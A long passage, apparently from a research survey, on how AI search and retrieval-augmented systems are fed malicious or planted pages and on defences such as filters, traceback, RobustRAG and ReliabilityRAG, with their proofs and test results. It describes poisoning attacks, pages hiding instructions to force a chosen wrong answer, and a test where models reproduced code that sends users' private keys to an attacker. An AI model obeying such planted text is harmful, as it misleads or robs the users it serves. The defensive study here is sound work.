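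These rates describe searches on subjects that criminals target, not everyday searches, because every query came from a malicious site that was online at the time. The researchers also left out harmful pages on otherwise harmless sites, since the keywords would have been irrelevant to what people visit those sites for. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the cases in which site reputation is most likely to fail. The products have also changed since the study, when ChatGPT Search ran on GPT-4o.

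Luo and colleagues then compared the engines with Google and Bing on 40 new queries. Both traditional search engines returned malicious pages more often than any of the AI engines, even in safe-search mode. This is a problem for the argument from decades of experience with spam. Luo and colleagues attribute the result partly to criminals optimising their sites to rank highly on traditional engines. The comparison also came after they had reported all the malicious links to the AI companies, and in their conference slides they describe the AI engines as safer than traditional ones after these reports.

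A separate experiment used a technical manual for a fictional cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that would have sent a user's private key to the site's owner. Eight models available through Perplexity reproduced the code and told users to insert their own key. Outside the experiment, a developer lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after running code from ChatGPT that led to a fake site. In the experiment, however, only a search for the invented platform would find the manual, so the models had no independent source to compare it with. A reputation filter could have excluded the site as new and unknown, but it would have excluded a genuine new platform for the same reason.

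### What screening costs

Luo and colleagues propose a defence that runs on the user's side after the engine has answered. An agent passes the answer to GPT-4.1, which checks it for phishing, malware, scams, spam, fake news and illegal content, and adds warnings or safer alternatives. The agent also runs a detector on each link. In one version, HtmlLLM-Detector, a language model receives the page's address and content, and mainly compares the address with the official one of any brand the page claims to represent. The user gets the original answer together with the warnings.

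This dealt with 78.3% of the main-risk answers. On a test set of 204 pages, the detector caught 67 of 83 malicious pages and wrongly flagged 13 of 121 harmless ones:

recall = 67/83 = 80.7%

false-positive rate = 13/121 = 10.7%

The second figure matches the paper's estimate that the defence reduces the available information by about 10.7%, a loss that Luo and colleagues consider minor.

An earlier version of the paper used a simpler detector, trained on features such as the age of the domain and the length of the address. With this detector, the agent left 12 of 70 high-risk answers uncorrected, compared with 64 when a language model checked the answers without a detector. But roughly 34% of all the links in the test were harmless ones that the detector flagged. The figure is approximate because one row of the results lists more risky links than links in total. One feature treats any address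 of 54 characters or more as suspicious. The address of the Task Force's home page has 45, so nearly any page on its site would count as suspicious by that measure.

Whether 10.7% is minor depends on how common bad pages are. Suppose that 4% of retrieved pages are bad, close to the share of content farms that Dong and colleagues found in Google results. Of 1,000 pages, 40 are then bad and 960 good, and a filter as accurate as HtmlLLM-Detector gives

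bad pages that get through = 40 × (1 − 0.807) ≈ 8

good pages lost = 960 × 0.107 ≈ 103.

The filter removes 32 bad pages and 103 good ones, so 76% of the pages it removes are good. With the same detector, only 16% of the flagged pages were harmless in the test by Luo and colleagues, because 41% of the test pages were malicious.

In return, the share of bad pages among those that remain falls from 4% to 0.9%. If the model reads five pages chosen at random, the chance that at least one is bad falls from 18.5% to 4.4%. A developer can trade one error for the other, as two invented filters show:

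| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Bad pages that get through | Good pages lost | Bad share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Lenient (invented) | 50% | 1% | 20 | 10 | 2.1% |
| HtmlLLM-Detector | 80.7% | 10.7% | 8 | 103 | 0.9% |
| Strict (invented) | 95% | 30% | 2 | 288 | 0.3% |

The test included only 121 harmless pages, so the detector's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%, which would mean losing roughly 60 to 170 good pages. Its recall would probably be lower for misleading articles than for the fraudulent sites it was designed to find. Dong and colleagues tried a simple filter on planted pages, and its recall was 44.2%. At that rate, about 22 of the 40 bad pages would get through.

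Losing good pages also matters more for some questions than for others. Losing a tenth of the pages on aspirin would hardly affect the woman's answer, because dozens of them repeat the same advice, but losing the only good page on a rare disease would leave the model without a good source. Filters that rely on age and reputation are more likely to make mistakes about small and recent sites, which are sometimes the only ones to cover a subject.

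### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some bad pages will get past every filter. Traceback methods start from a bad answer and look for the document that caused it, so that someone can remove it. The basic idea is to take a document away and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. In the notation used earlier, with r for the answer and D for the retrieved documents, the influence of document d is

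influence(d) = log p(r | q, D) − log p(r | q, D without d).

A large value means the answer depended on d. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes several methods for detecting this dependence. ContextCite identifies the parts of the input that support a statement. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin analyse a document's search ranking, its relevance to the question and how much it affects the output. AttnTrace uses attention to reduce the computation required.

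Removing one document at a time to measure its influence fails when documents duplicate each other. If two planted pages make the same claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to have any influence. Testing every combination would find them, but 20 documents have more than a million combinations, so a practical method has to estimate each document's influence.

Traceback can also lead to a page with no errors, such as an article for heart-attack survivors that the model misapplied to the healthy 62-year-old woman. Deleting the article would deprive survivors of good advice.

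The bigger limitation is that someone must first notice that an answer is wrong. The survey calls traceback largely diagnostic rather than preventive. Even then, only the owner of a corpus can delete the document permanently. The developer of a web search agent can block an address, but the same text may reappear at another one. Luo and colleagues did a manual form of traceback when they reported malicious links to the AI companies, and this seems to have helped with those links. Yet their slides for the August 2025 conference state that the fictional platform's manual still misled o3-mini with search.

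### Who decides which sources are bad

The most common objection to filtering is that false text can look normal. Supporters can reply that reputation and provenance don't depend on how a page reads. Filtering on these works against impostors but not against errors or outdated advice from respected institutions.

A filter based on reputation also disadvantages new and minority sources. The first doctors to report a side effect may publish on a site that nobody links to. Judging the publisher's reputation instead of the individual page's can partly solve this. Such a filter would have admitted the Task Force's 2022 statement on the first day because its publisher was well known. A developer can also label unknown sites as unknown instead of bad and have a person review them, but this is practical only for a corpus of limited size.

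Critics add that the developer of an agent rarely controls the search index. This was true of some products that Luo and colleagues tested, but not all. ChatGPT Search relied partly on outside search providers, while Perplexity had built its own crawler, index and ranking method. A developer without an index can still screen the results, as the defence by Luo and colleagues does, but this takes extra computing and slows the answer. Such a developer also cannot recover good pages that the search company ranked too low to return.

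The hardest objection is political, because whoever sets the reputation scores influences what users can find out. The instructions that Luo and colleagues wrote for GPT-4.1 show how easily this can happen in a tool meant to stop fraud. They define illegal content as including anything that breaches the cybersecurity regulations "of all countries". Read literally, this would let one government's rules against a news site count against the site everywhere. The instructions also list political bias, alongside health misinformation and pseudoscience, as an example of claims that reputable sources can easily debunk. Searching a narrow range of sources can also make a system look safer. Luo and colleagues suspect that Doubao and Kimi returned fewer malicious links because they search mainly Chinese websites.

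Supporters answer that selection is unavoidable. A search engine that returns ten pages out of millions has already excluded nearly everything, usually by unpublished rules. With an explicit filter, the developer can at least publish the criteria, record what was removed and give site owners a way to appeal. The case for exclusion is much stronger for some pages than for others. Anyone can check whether a site is impersonating a bank, while experts may disagree for years about a health claim.

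For disputed claims, a milder option is to rank a page lower instead of removing it. This is a compromise in a traditional search engine, because readers can still scroll down to the page. But if a model reads only the top five results, moving a page from fifth place to sixth has the same effect on the answer as deleting it.

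## The view that no single document should decide the answer

Every filter lets some bad pages through. The detector that Luo and colleagues built missed about a fifth of the malicious pages in its test. Some researchers therefore design systems that still answer correctly when a few of the retrieved documents are bad.

A system that fails only when it reads two or more bad pages is much safer than one that fails when it reads just one. If 0.9% of the pages left after filtering are bad, as in the earlier calculation, and the model reads ten, the chance that at least one is bad is 8.6%, while the chance that two or more are bad is only 0.3%. This assumes that bad pages turn up independently, which is reasonable when they are accidental but not when an attacker plants several at once.

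Such a system also doesn't have to recognise falsehoods. A fluent false article may look exactly like a true one, but it is still only one document among ten. Limiting each document's influence also makes certified robustness possible, which training a model to judge sources does not.

### Answering from each document separately

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wagner and colleagues (2024) presented RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defence of this kind with a formal guarantee. Ordinary RAG puts all the documents into one prompt, where a single page can change how the model treats the others. RobustRAG shows the model one document at a time, so a bad document can affect only the answer the model gives from it.

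Combining the answers is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" agree without matching. The first of two methods uses keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, or replies "I don't know" if the document doesn't help.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. The program drops every keyword with a count below μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of documents that produced an answer.
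4. The model receives the question and the remaining keywords, without the documents, and writes the final answer.

For short answers, α is 0.3 and β is 3. If all ten documents produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in at least three of them. One test question asked which species' females fake their own deaths to avoid males. Four of the five pages gave frogs as the answer and one gave dragonflies. The threshold was 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the method kept "frog", dropped "dragonfly" and answered "female frogs".

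Keywords lose a lot of information. The program keeps nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, but not verbs or the word "not". It would keep only "aspirin" from both "start taking aspirin" and "do not start taking aspirin", so the answer given to the 62-year-old woman would depend on what the model had learned in training.

The second method, secure decoding, combines probabilities instead. It needs access to the probability that the model gives each possible next word. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.) For each useful document j, the model computes a list vj of these probabilities from the question, that document and the answer so far. RobustRAG averages the lists over the set J of useful documents:

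v = (1/|J|) Σj∈J vj

If the most probable word leads the second by more than a margin η, RobustRAG adds it to the answer. Otherwise it adds the word the model would have chosen without documents. It then does the same for the next word. Since no probability exceeds 1, one bad document among ten useful ones can raise a word's average by at most 0.1.

### What the certificate proves

RobustRAG's certificate follows the earlier definition of certified robustness but adds a score. Let A(D, k′) be all the lists that an attacker could turn the k retrieved documents D into with k′ documents of their own. F is the defended system and g the right answer. The system is certifiably robust at level τ on question q if

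score( F(q, D′), g ) ≥ τ for every D′ in A(D, k′).

Certified accuracy is the average τ over a set of test questions. Factual questions are scored 0 or 1, so for them it is the share of questions with a provably correct answer.

A simple vote shows how anyone can prove this about infinitely many possible attacks. Suppose that ten documents vote on whether the woman should start taking aspirin. Seven support the true answer (no), two support the rival answer and one abstains. An attacker does the most damage by replacing documents that support the true answer:

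| Documents replaced | True answer | Rival | Abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Answer stands |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Answer stands |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Answer stands |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Answer falls |

Each replacement takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the rival. If the leader starts with A votes and the runner-up with B, the leader still wins in the worst case when

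A − k′ > B + k′, which is the same as A − B > 2k′.

The leading answer here is ahead by 5 votes. Replacing a genuine document with a planted one can reduce that lead by at most 2, so two planted documents cannot change the answer, but three could. Their wording makes no difference, because each has only one vote.

Xiang and colleagues use this rule for attackers who can rewrite existing documents. Their main certificate covers a weaker attacker, who can only insert new ones. Inserted documents push the k′ lowest-ranked originals off the list but cannot change the others, so the leading answer must be ahead by more than k′ among the k − k′ originals that remain. In the example, if three insertions pushed out the two rivals and the abstaining document, the true answer would win by 7 to 3. If the insertions instead pushed out three documents that supported the true answer, it would lose by 4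 to 5.

RobustRAG uses a plain vote only for multiple-choice questions. For the keyword method, the proof sorts keywords by their counts in the remaining originals. If e planted documents produce an answer, the threshold is μ′ = min(α(n + e), β), where n now counts only originals. A keyword with a count of at least μ′ always stays, and one with a count below μ′ − e is always excluded. The attacker decides whether keywords with counts in between stay. The certification procedure runs the model on every combination of these undecided keywords and takes the worst score. If there are more than 15, it records a score of zero instead.

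This reasoning requires μ′ to be greater than e. Otherwise the attacker could get a new word onto the list using planted documents alone. With the settings above and one planted document, at least three original documents must produce an answer. The pseudocode in the 2024 paper contains no check for this, so its certificates for questions with fewer useful documents are doubtful.

In secure decoding, the leading word is safe if the sum of its probabilities across the remaining original documents exceeds the runner-up's by more than kη + k′. If the lead is smaller, the system may use the word it would have chosen without documents. Certification fails if the lead is so small that the attacker could insert a word of their choice.

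The certification procedure needs the right answer and the documents as they were before any attack. A developer can therefore compute certified accuracy on test questions, but the system can't certify the answer it gives the woman. The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. Xiang and colleagues count a short answer as correct if it contains the expected words, so an answer that names both the right option and the attacker's could be counted as correct.

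### How RobustRAG performed

The tests used 100 questions each from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, and Natural Questions, with ten Google results per question. The attacker had one page. It either contained an instruction to give a chosen wrong answer or repeated false text supporting that answer ten times. These are the percentages of correct answers from Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023:

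| Questions and method | No attack | Certified, one inserted page | Hidden instruction | False text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary retrieval | 69 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 59 | 45 | 58 | 57 |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 58 | 41 | 57 | 55 |
| Natural Questions, ordinary retrieval | 61 | 0 | 8 | 41 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 54 | 47 | 54 | 55 |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 62 | 34 | 61 | 62 |

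Ordinary retrieval has a certified accuracy of zero because nobody can prove that its answers will stay correct under attack, though not every attack succeeds. On RealtimeQA, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in 66% to 80% of responses from ordinary retrieval and in 5% to 9% of those from RobustRAG. When there was no attack, RobustRAG was about ten percentage points less accurate than ordinary retrieval on these questions.

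Certified accuracy is most informative when compared with the accuracy of a model that doesn't search, since planted pages cannot affect such a model. Without search, Mistral-7B answered 8% of the RealtimeQA questions and 30% of the Natural Questions correctly. RobustRAG did better on both, even in the worst case. For short biographies, however, switching search off gave a better worst-case result than RobustRAG. A language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100, and Mistral-7B received 59.4 without search. With RobustRAG, its best certified score was 51.2, achieved with a margin of η = 0.4 that made it rely heavily on words chosen without documents.

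The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more pages. With slightly stricter keyword settings, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 44% with one inserted page to 34% with three. If the attacker could rewrite three existing pages instead, certified accuracy was 28% for the keyword method and 6% for the decoding method.

### ReliabilityRAG and the contradiction graph

In the NeurIPS paper *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object that RobustRAG loses too much information and ignores the order of search results. Their system uses separate answers only to choose documents, then gives the model the full text of those documents together.

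As in RobustRAG, the model first answers from each document alone, and the system drops documents that lead to "I don't know". A second, smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers is contradictory. The system builds a graph with the documents as points and joins two documents with an edge if that probability is 0.5 or more. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no edges between them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

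Suppose that a search about aspirin returns five documents, in this order:

| Rank | Document | Answer from this document alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task Force statement, 2022 | Do not start |
| 2 | Hospital leaflet | Do not start |
| 3 | Article on side effects | Aspirin can cause bleeding |
| 4 | Planted page | Start |
| 5 | Second planted page | Start |

Documents 1 and 2 each contradict documents 4 and 5, which gives four edges: 1–4, 1–5, 2–4 and 2–5. Document 3, the article on side effects, contradicts none of the others. The largest sets without an edge are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. The system chooses {1, 2, 3} because it contains the top result. If the planted pages had ranked first and second, the system would have chosen them and the article instead.

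The tie arises because the article supports neither answer. Shen and colleagues prove that the system selects exactly the sound documents if these are in the majority, never contradict each other, and each contradict every malicious one. The k − k′ sound documents then form a set without edges. Any such set that includes a malicious document must exclude all the sound ones, so it has at most k′ members, fewer than k − k′. If the article had said "do not start", {1, 2, 3} would have been the only largest set in any order.

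Checking every subset takes milliseconds for up to 20 documents, but the number of subsets doubles with each further document. For longer lists, the system draws small random samples, favouring higher-ranked documents, then answers the question from each sample and builds the graph from these answers. In the tests, it drew 20 samples of two documents each from 50 results and gave each document 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it.

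If malicious documents hold a share h of the total weight, a sample of two is clean with probability (1 − h)². For h = 0.1 this is 0.81. Shen and colleagues show that the chance of half or more of the 20 samples containing a malicious document is then at most

exp( −2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)² ) ≈ 2.1%.

With these weights, the top result holds about 10% of the total, so the calculation applies to an attacker who controls that page. But when the researchers planted a page at the top of the RealtimeQA results, the system with Mistral-7B selected it for 61.4% of questions. The researchers cite irrelevant results as one reason. Only 26% of the documents contained the right answer word for word, and removing useless ones leaves the planted page with much more than 10% of the remaining weight. When the page was planted at rank 25, the system selected it for 12.3% of questions, and at rank 50 for 0.8%.

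The tests also covered newer models than RobustRAG's original ones. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with ten documents. The attacker hid an instruction in either the first or the last of them. The question scores are percentages of correct answers, and the biography scores run from 0 to 100:

| Task and method | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
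|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary retrieval | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions, ordinary retrieval | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, ordinary retrieval | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
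| Biographies, RobustRAG keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and its advantage was greatest for biographies, where a list of keywords is a poor substitute for the documents. RobustRAG sometimes did better when the attacker controlled the top result in a longer list. In that situation, with 50 documents and Llama-3.2-3B, RobustRAG answered 52.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 50.4% for ReliabilityRAG.

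RobustRAG's certificate guarantees that the final answer is correct, while ReliabilityRAG's theorems concern only which documents the model reads. These theorems do not yield a certified accuracy, because a model can still misread sound documents.

Both systems query the model once per document or sample before giving the final answer. With Mistral-7B on one A100 graphics processor, ReliabilityRAG raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten documents, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50. Comparing the answers and searching the graph took a few hundredths of a second. For RobustRAG, answering and certifying 100 short questions took less than half an hour, but certifying 50 biographies took up to 24 hours. Certification is a test that developers run in advance, so users would not wait for it.

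### Successors in 2026

Later systems try to avoid the repeated model calls. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every group of n documents and represents each group by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups and uses the group at its centre. The method requires most groups to be clean, meaning free of planted documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two documents are planted, but only 21, less than half, are clean if three are planted.

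Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, when a fifth of the retrieved texts are poisoned. Their certificate limits how far planted documents can move the combined embedding. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and two passages that differ only by the word "not" can have very similar embeddings.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how adding each document to the question changes the internal state of a separate model. They subtract the average change from each measurement, find the centre of the results and keep the documents closest to it, up to half of the total (rounded up). For k documents this takes k + 1 runs of the separate model but only one call to the model that answers. They prove that the selection contains no planted document if planted ones are in the minority and their effects lie far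 enough from those of sound documents. The second condition assumes much of what a critic would want proved, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not meet it.

In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) keep all the documents in one prompt but stop the model from relating them to each other while processing them. This needs only a small change to the model's attention mechanism, and adding it to existing defences improved those defences' results. But the answer still draws on all the documents together, so this isolation doesn't by itself limit how much one document can change the answer.

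### When the assumptions fail

Both proofs assume that a single document, or a small sample, can answer the question. When the answer depends on combining documents, reading them separately makes the attack easier. Suppose someone asks which of two drugs regulators approved first, and each date is on a different page. A model that reads either page alone would answer "I don't know", so a planted page that names one of the drugs would supply the only answer. RobustRAG's threshold would then be 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the attacker's keyword would pass, and ReliabilityRAG would have only one document left to select.

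Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. If the parts are independent, their certified accuracies multiply. At the 47% certified accuracy of the keyword method on Natural Questions, a question with two parts would have 22% and one with three parts 10%.

Several copies of one falsehood break the assumption that the attacker controls at most k′ documents. The attacker only needs to poison a large share of the few documents that a search returns for one question. Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning a large share of a database is too expensive to be realistic, but this attack doesn't require that. The vote count also treats copies as independent sources, so ten blogs that repeat the 2016 aspirin advice get ten votes.

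*Cordon-MAS* (2026) tested a checker that compared documents with each other, and it approved 64.1% of the false claims when all the planted documents agreed. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines three defences, including a consistency check. Once the planted documents had got past the first defence, attacks succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% for a system with no defence. A consistency check can make things worse in this situation because it may discard the sound documents if they are in the minority. For future work, the paper suggests a consistency measure that tolerates a poisoned majority and quotas that force the system to use a variety of sources.

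The assumption that the documents would give the right answer if nobody interfered fails when only a minority of them are correct. For a RealtimeQA question about which organisation had suffered a cyberattack on its unclassified websites, only one of five pages pointed to the correct answer, NATO, and the other answers all differed. Every keyword had a count of 1, below the threshold of 1.2, so the model received an empty list and guessed "NASA". Ordinary retrieval had found the right answer. The certificate is still valid, because RobustRAG never certifies a question that it gets wrong without an attack, but certified accuracy can't rise above the accuracy of the vote.

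The Task Force's new aspirin advice was also in the minority on the day it came out. ReliabilityRAG's preference for higher-ranked documents wouldn't have helped, since it uses rank only to choose between sets of equal size. Giving extra weight to documents that announce a correction would help, but attackers can imitate them. In the *Cordon-MAS* experiment, the planted documents presented their false claims as updates to earlier findings. When the checker also used the model's own knowledge to judge whether claims were plausible, it approved only 31.8% of them. But a model trained on the old aspirin advice might have found the real update implausible too.

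ReliabilityRAG also needs reliable judgements of contradiction. For imperfect judgements, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a malicious document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and

ε1 < μ/m and ε2 < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em).

Here ε1 is the rate of false contradictions between sound documents, ε2 is the rate of missed contradictions between sound and malicious ones, m is the number of sound documents, e is about 2.718, and μ and δ are small constants. With eight sound documents out of ten and μ = 0.25, ε1 must be below 3.1% and ε2 below about 23%. The model that judges contradictions misjudges about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. These figures include other kinds of mistake, so they don't prove that the conditions fail, but they give little reason to think that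 the conditions hold. In simulations with ε1 at 5% and ε2 up to 40%, the system rarely selected a malicious document until more than about three in ten documents were malicious.

The proof and the simulations assume that errors on different pairs are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose the checker misses 20% of real contradictions. If its errors are independent, the probability that it misses all seven contradictions between a planted answer and seven sound documents is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. But the planted answer appears in all seven comparisons. If its vague wording causes the checker to miss one contradiction, it may cause the checker to miss them all, and the probability could be as high as 20%.

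Shen and colleagues tried this kind of evasion by making the planted page produce "A or B", where A was the right answer and B the wrong one. For a page at the top of 50 results, this raised the selection rate from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it saw the other documents. In another experiment, they made the checker's verdicts worthless by reversing them at random half of the time. Mistral-7B still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with the planted page in last place, compared with 12% for ordinary retrieval. Contradictions cannot explain that difference, so part of the protection must come from other steps, such as giving the model fewer documents to read.

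Search agents violate the certificate's assumption of a fixed list of documents. The certificate compares the results of one search with and without the attacker's pages, and every document the attacker didn't write or displace stays the same. In an agent, a page planted in the first round can change all the documents retrieved in later rounds. An attacker who plants one page in each of five rounds also controls five documents, even though no single round exceeds a limit of one.

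Certifying each round separately would not solve this. RobustRAG guarantees that the answer in each round is correct, but the wording can still vary. "Aspirin causes bleeding" and "doctors no longer recommend aspirin" can both be correct, yet they may lead an agent to search for quite different things next. The guarantee would carry over to the next round only if the attacker could not change the next query, or if the developer certified every query that might follow.

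## The view that answers should be checked and sometimes withheld

Some researchers would put the main safeguard after the model has written its answer. The system would compare the answer with its sources, remove claims the sources don't support, and decline to answer when the evidence is too weak. They reason that nobody can certify every query a search agent might write over many rounds. The user sees only the finished answer, so a check at that point can stop an error whether it began with a bad query or a planted page.

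The checker also has a narrower task than the model that wrote the answer, since it only has to decide whether one page supports one claim. Because the checker can be a separate program, a developer can add it to a commercial model that they cannot retrain.

Supporters also argue that answering "not found" does less harm than giving a wrong answer with a citation. Readers who are told that the search found nothing reliable can look elsewhere, but a wrong answer next to a link gives them little reason to. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people who see an AI summary on Google rarely check it against its sources.

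How sure a system should be before it answers depends on the cost of an error. Let a correct answer be worth 1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the answer is right with probability p, giving it is worth

p − (1 − p)c,

which is above zero when p > c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad, as it might be for a drug dose, the threshold is 90%.

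### Checking an answer claim by claim

*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, illustrates the basic checking procedure. It instructs a model to list each claim in a text, sort the claim's citations into those that support it and those that don't, and record whether the supporting ones cover the whole claim.

Suppose the healthy woman of 62 receives a short answer telling her not to start daily aspirin because it makes major bleeding and death more likely. The answer cites the Task Force's 2022 statement for the advice and the bleeding risk, and an invented hospital leaflet for the risk of death. The search also returned the 2016 statement.

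| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Other retrieved pages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not start daily aspirin at 62 to prevent a first heart attack | Task Force, 2022 | Yes | The 2016 statement leaves the decision to the individual | Keep, and explain that the advice has changed |
| Aspirin raises the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58% | Task Force, 2022 | Yes | The leaflet warns of bleeding but gives no figure | Keep |
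| Aspirin makes death more likely | Hospital leaflet | No, it mentions only bleeding | The 2022 statement reports no significant effect on deaths | Remove or correct |

The claims about bleeding and death might share a sentence, so a checker that judged whole sentences would have to accept or reject both. Comparison with other pages adds a second test only if those pages are independent. If the hospital copied the warning in its leaflet from the Task Force, the leaflet adds no new evidence about bleeding.

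When sources conflict, the system can tell the user instead of silently choosing one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts clearly reporting the disagreement as a proper form of abstention. For the aspirin question, reporting only that two statements disagree would be a poor answer, because one has replaced the other. Conflicts are also hard for systems to recognise. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in one fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

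Automatic checkers make mistakes too. For *GANDR* (2026), a system that answers legal questions, two people with legal training labelled claims that its checker had already judged. The checker had flagged 87.5% of the claims they considered faulty, and 80% of the claims it flagged were faulty by their labels. The sample contained 37 claims for each of the checker's four verdicts, one of which was "supported", so only a quarter of the sample had passed. The two rates imply that about a third of those passed claims were faulty. If the checker passes most claims in ordinary use, it will miss a larger share of faulty claims than the 12.5% it missed in this sample. It also cannot catch a faulty claim that it left out when it split the answer into claims.

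Subtle errors are harder to find than obvious ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker that was set to catch 90% of deliberately mismatched citations but caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported in a separate collection.

A model can also recheck its own work. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), systems reviewed their own claims that an earlier paper closely matched a research question. They rejected 21 of 26 wrong claims, but also 3 of 12 correct ones.

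### How often citations support the text

A citation can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three models gave when answering biomedical research questions. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests through the companies' APIs. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system. Other cited pages supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer didn't cite, so the user could not see the evidence. At least 15% to 20% had no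 support in anything the search returned. In the ChatGPT conversations, a language model rated the unsupported claims 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 3,611 health questions. They could compare about half of the 24,060 statements in these overviews with a cited page. An automatic checker found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements compared. After correcting for the checker's strictness, the researchers estimated the true figure at 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of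 the cited pages recommended.

Results for simple factual questions were somewhat better. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building such checkers, tested AI Overviews for the New York Times. In early 2026, about 91% of overviews contained the correct answer and the cited sources supported 67% of all claims, but only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages its links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page didn't count. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google says the study has "serious holes".

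It is hard to tell whether citations are improving because studies use different methods. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations were accurate in three AI search engines. For agents that write long research reports, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test that found accuracies of 78% to 94% and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

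Better citations may not mean more accurate answers. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the others. This may be because the model answers from memory and then looks for pages to cite. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a related finding by van Dort and Heuss that a model's decision to attach a citation can be separated from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

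### Why user approval is a poor training signal

Companies could rely on users to reward good citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested what users reward through a website where people put questions to two anonymous search-augmented models side by side and voted for the better response. In seven weeks in spring 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

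They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of each competitor from pairwise results. With additional terms for the features of the responses, it has the form

log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = sA − sB + β1z1 + β2z2 + ...

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the standardised difference between the responses in one feature, such as length, and each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning votes. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so people tended to prefer responses with more citations.

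For about 800 conversations, a language model then checked whether each cited page supported its claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so one standard unit more of each multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.29 = 1.34 and e^0.27 = 1.31, respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

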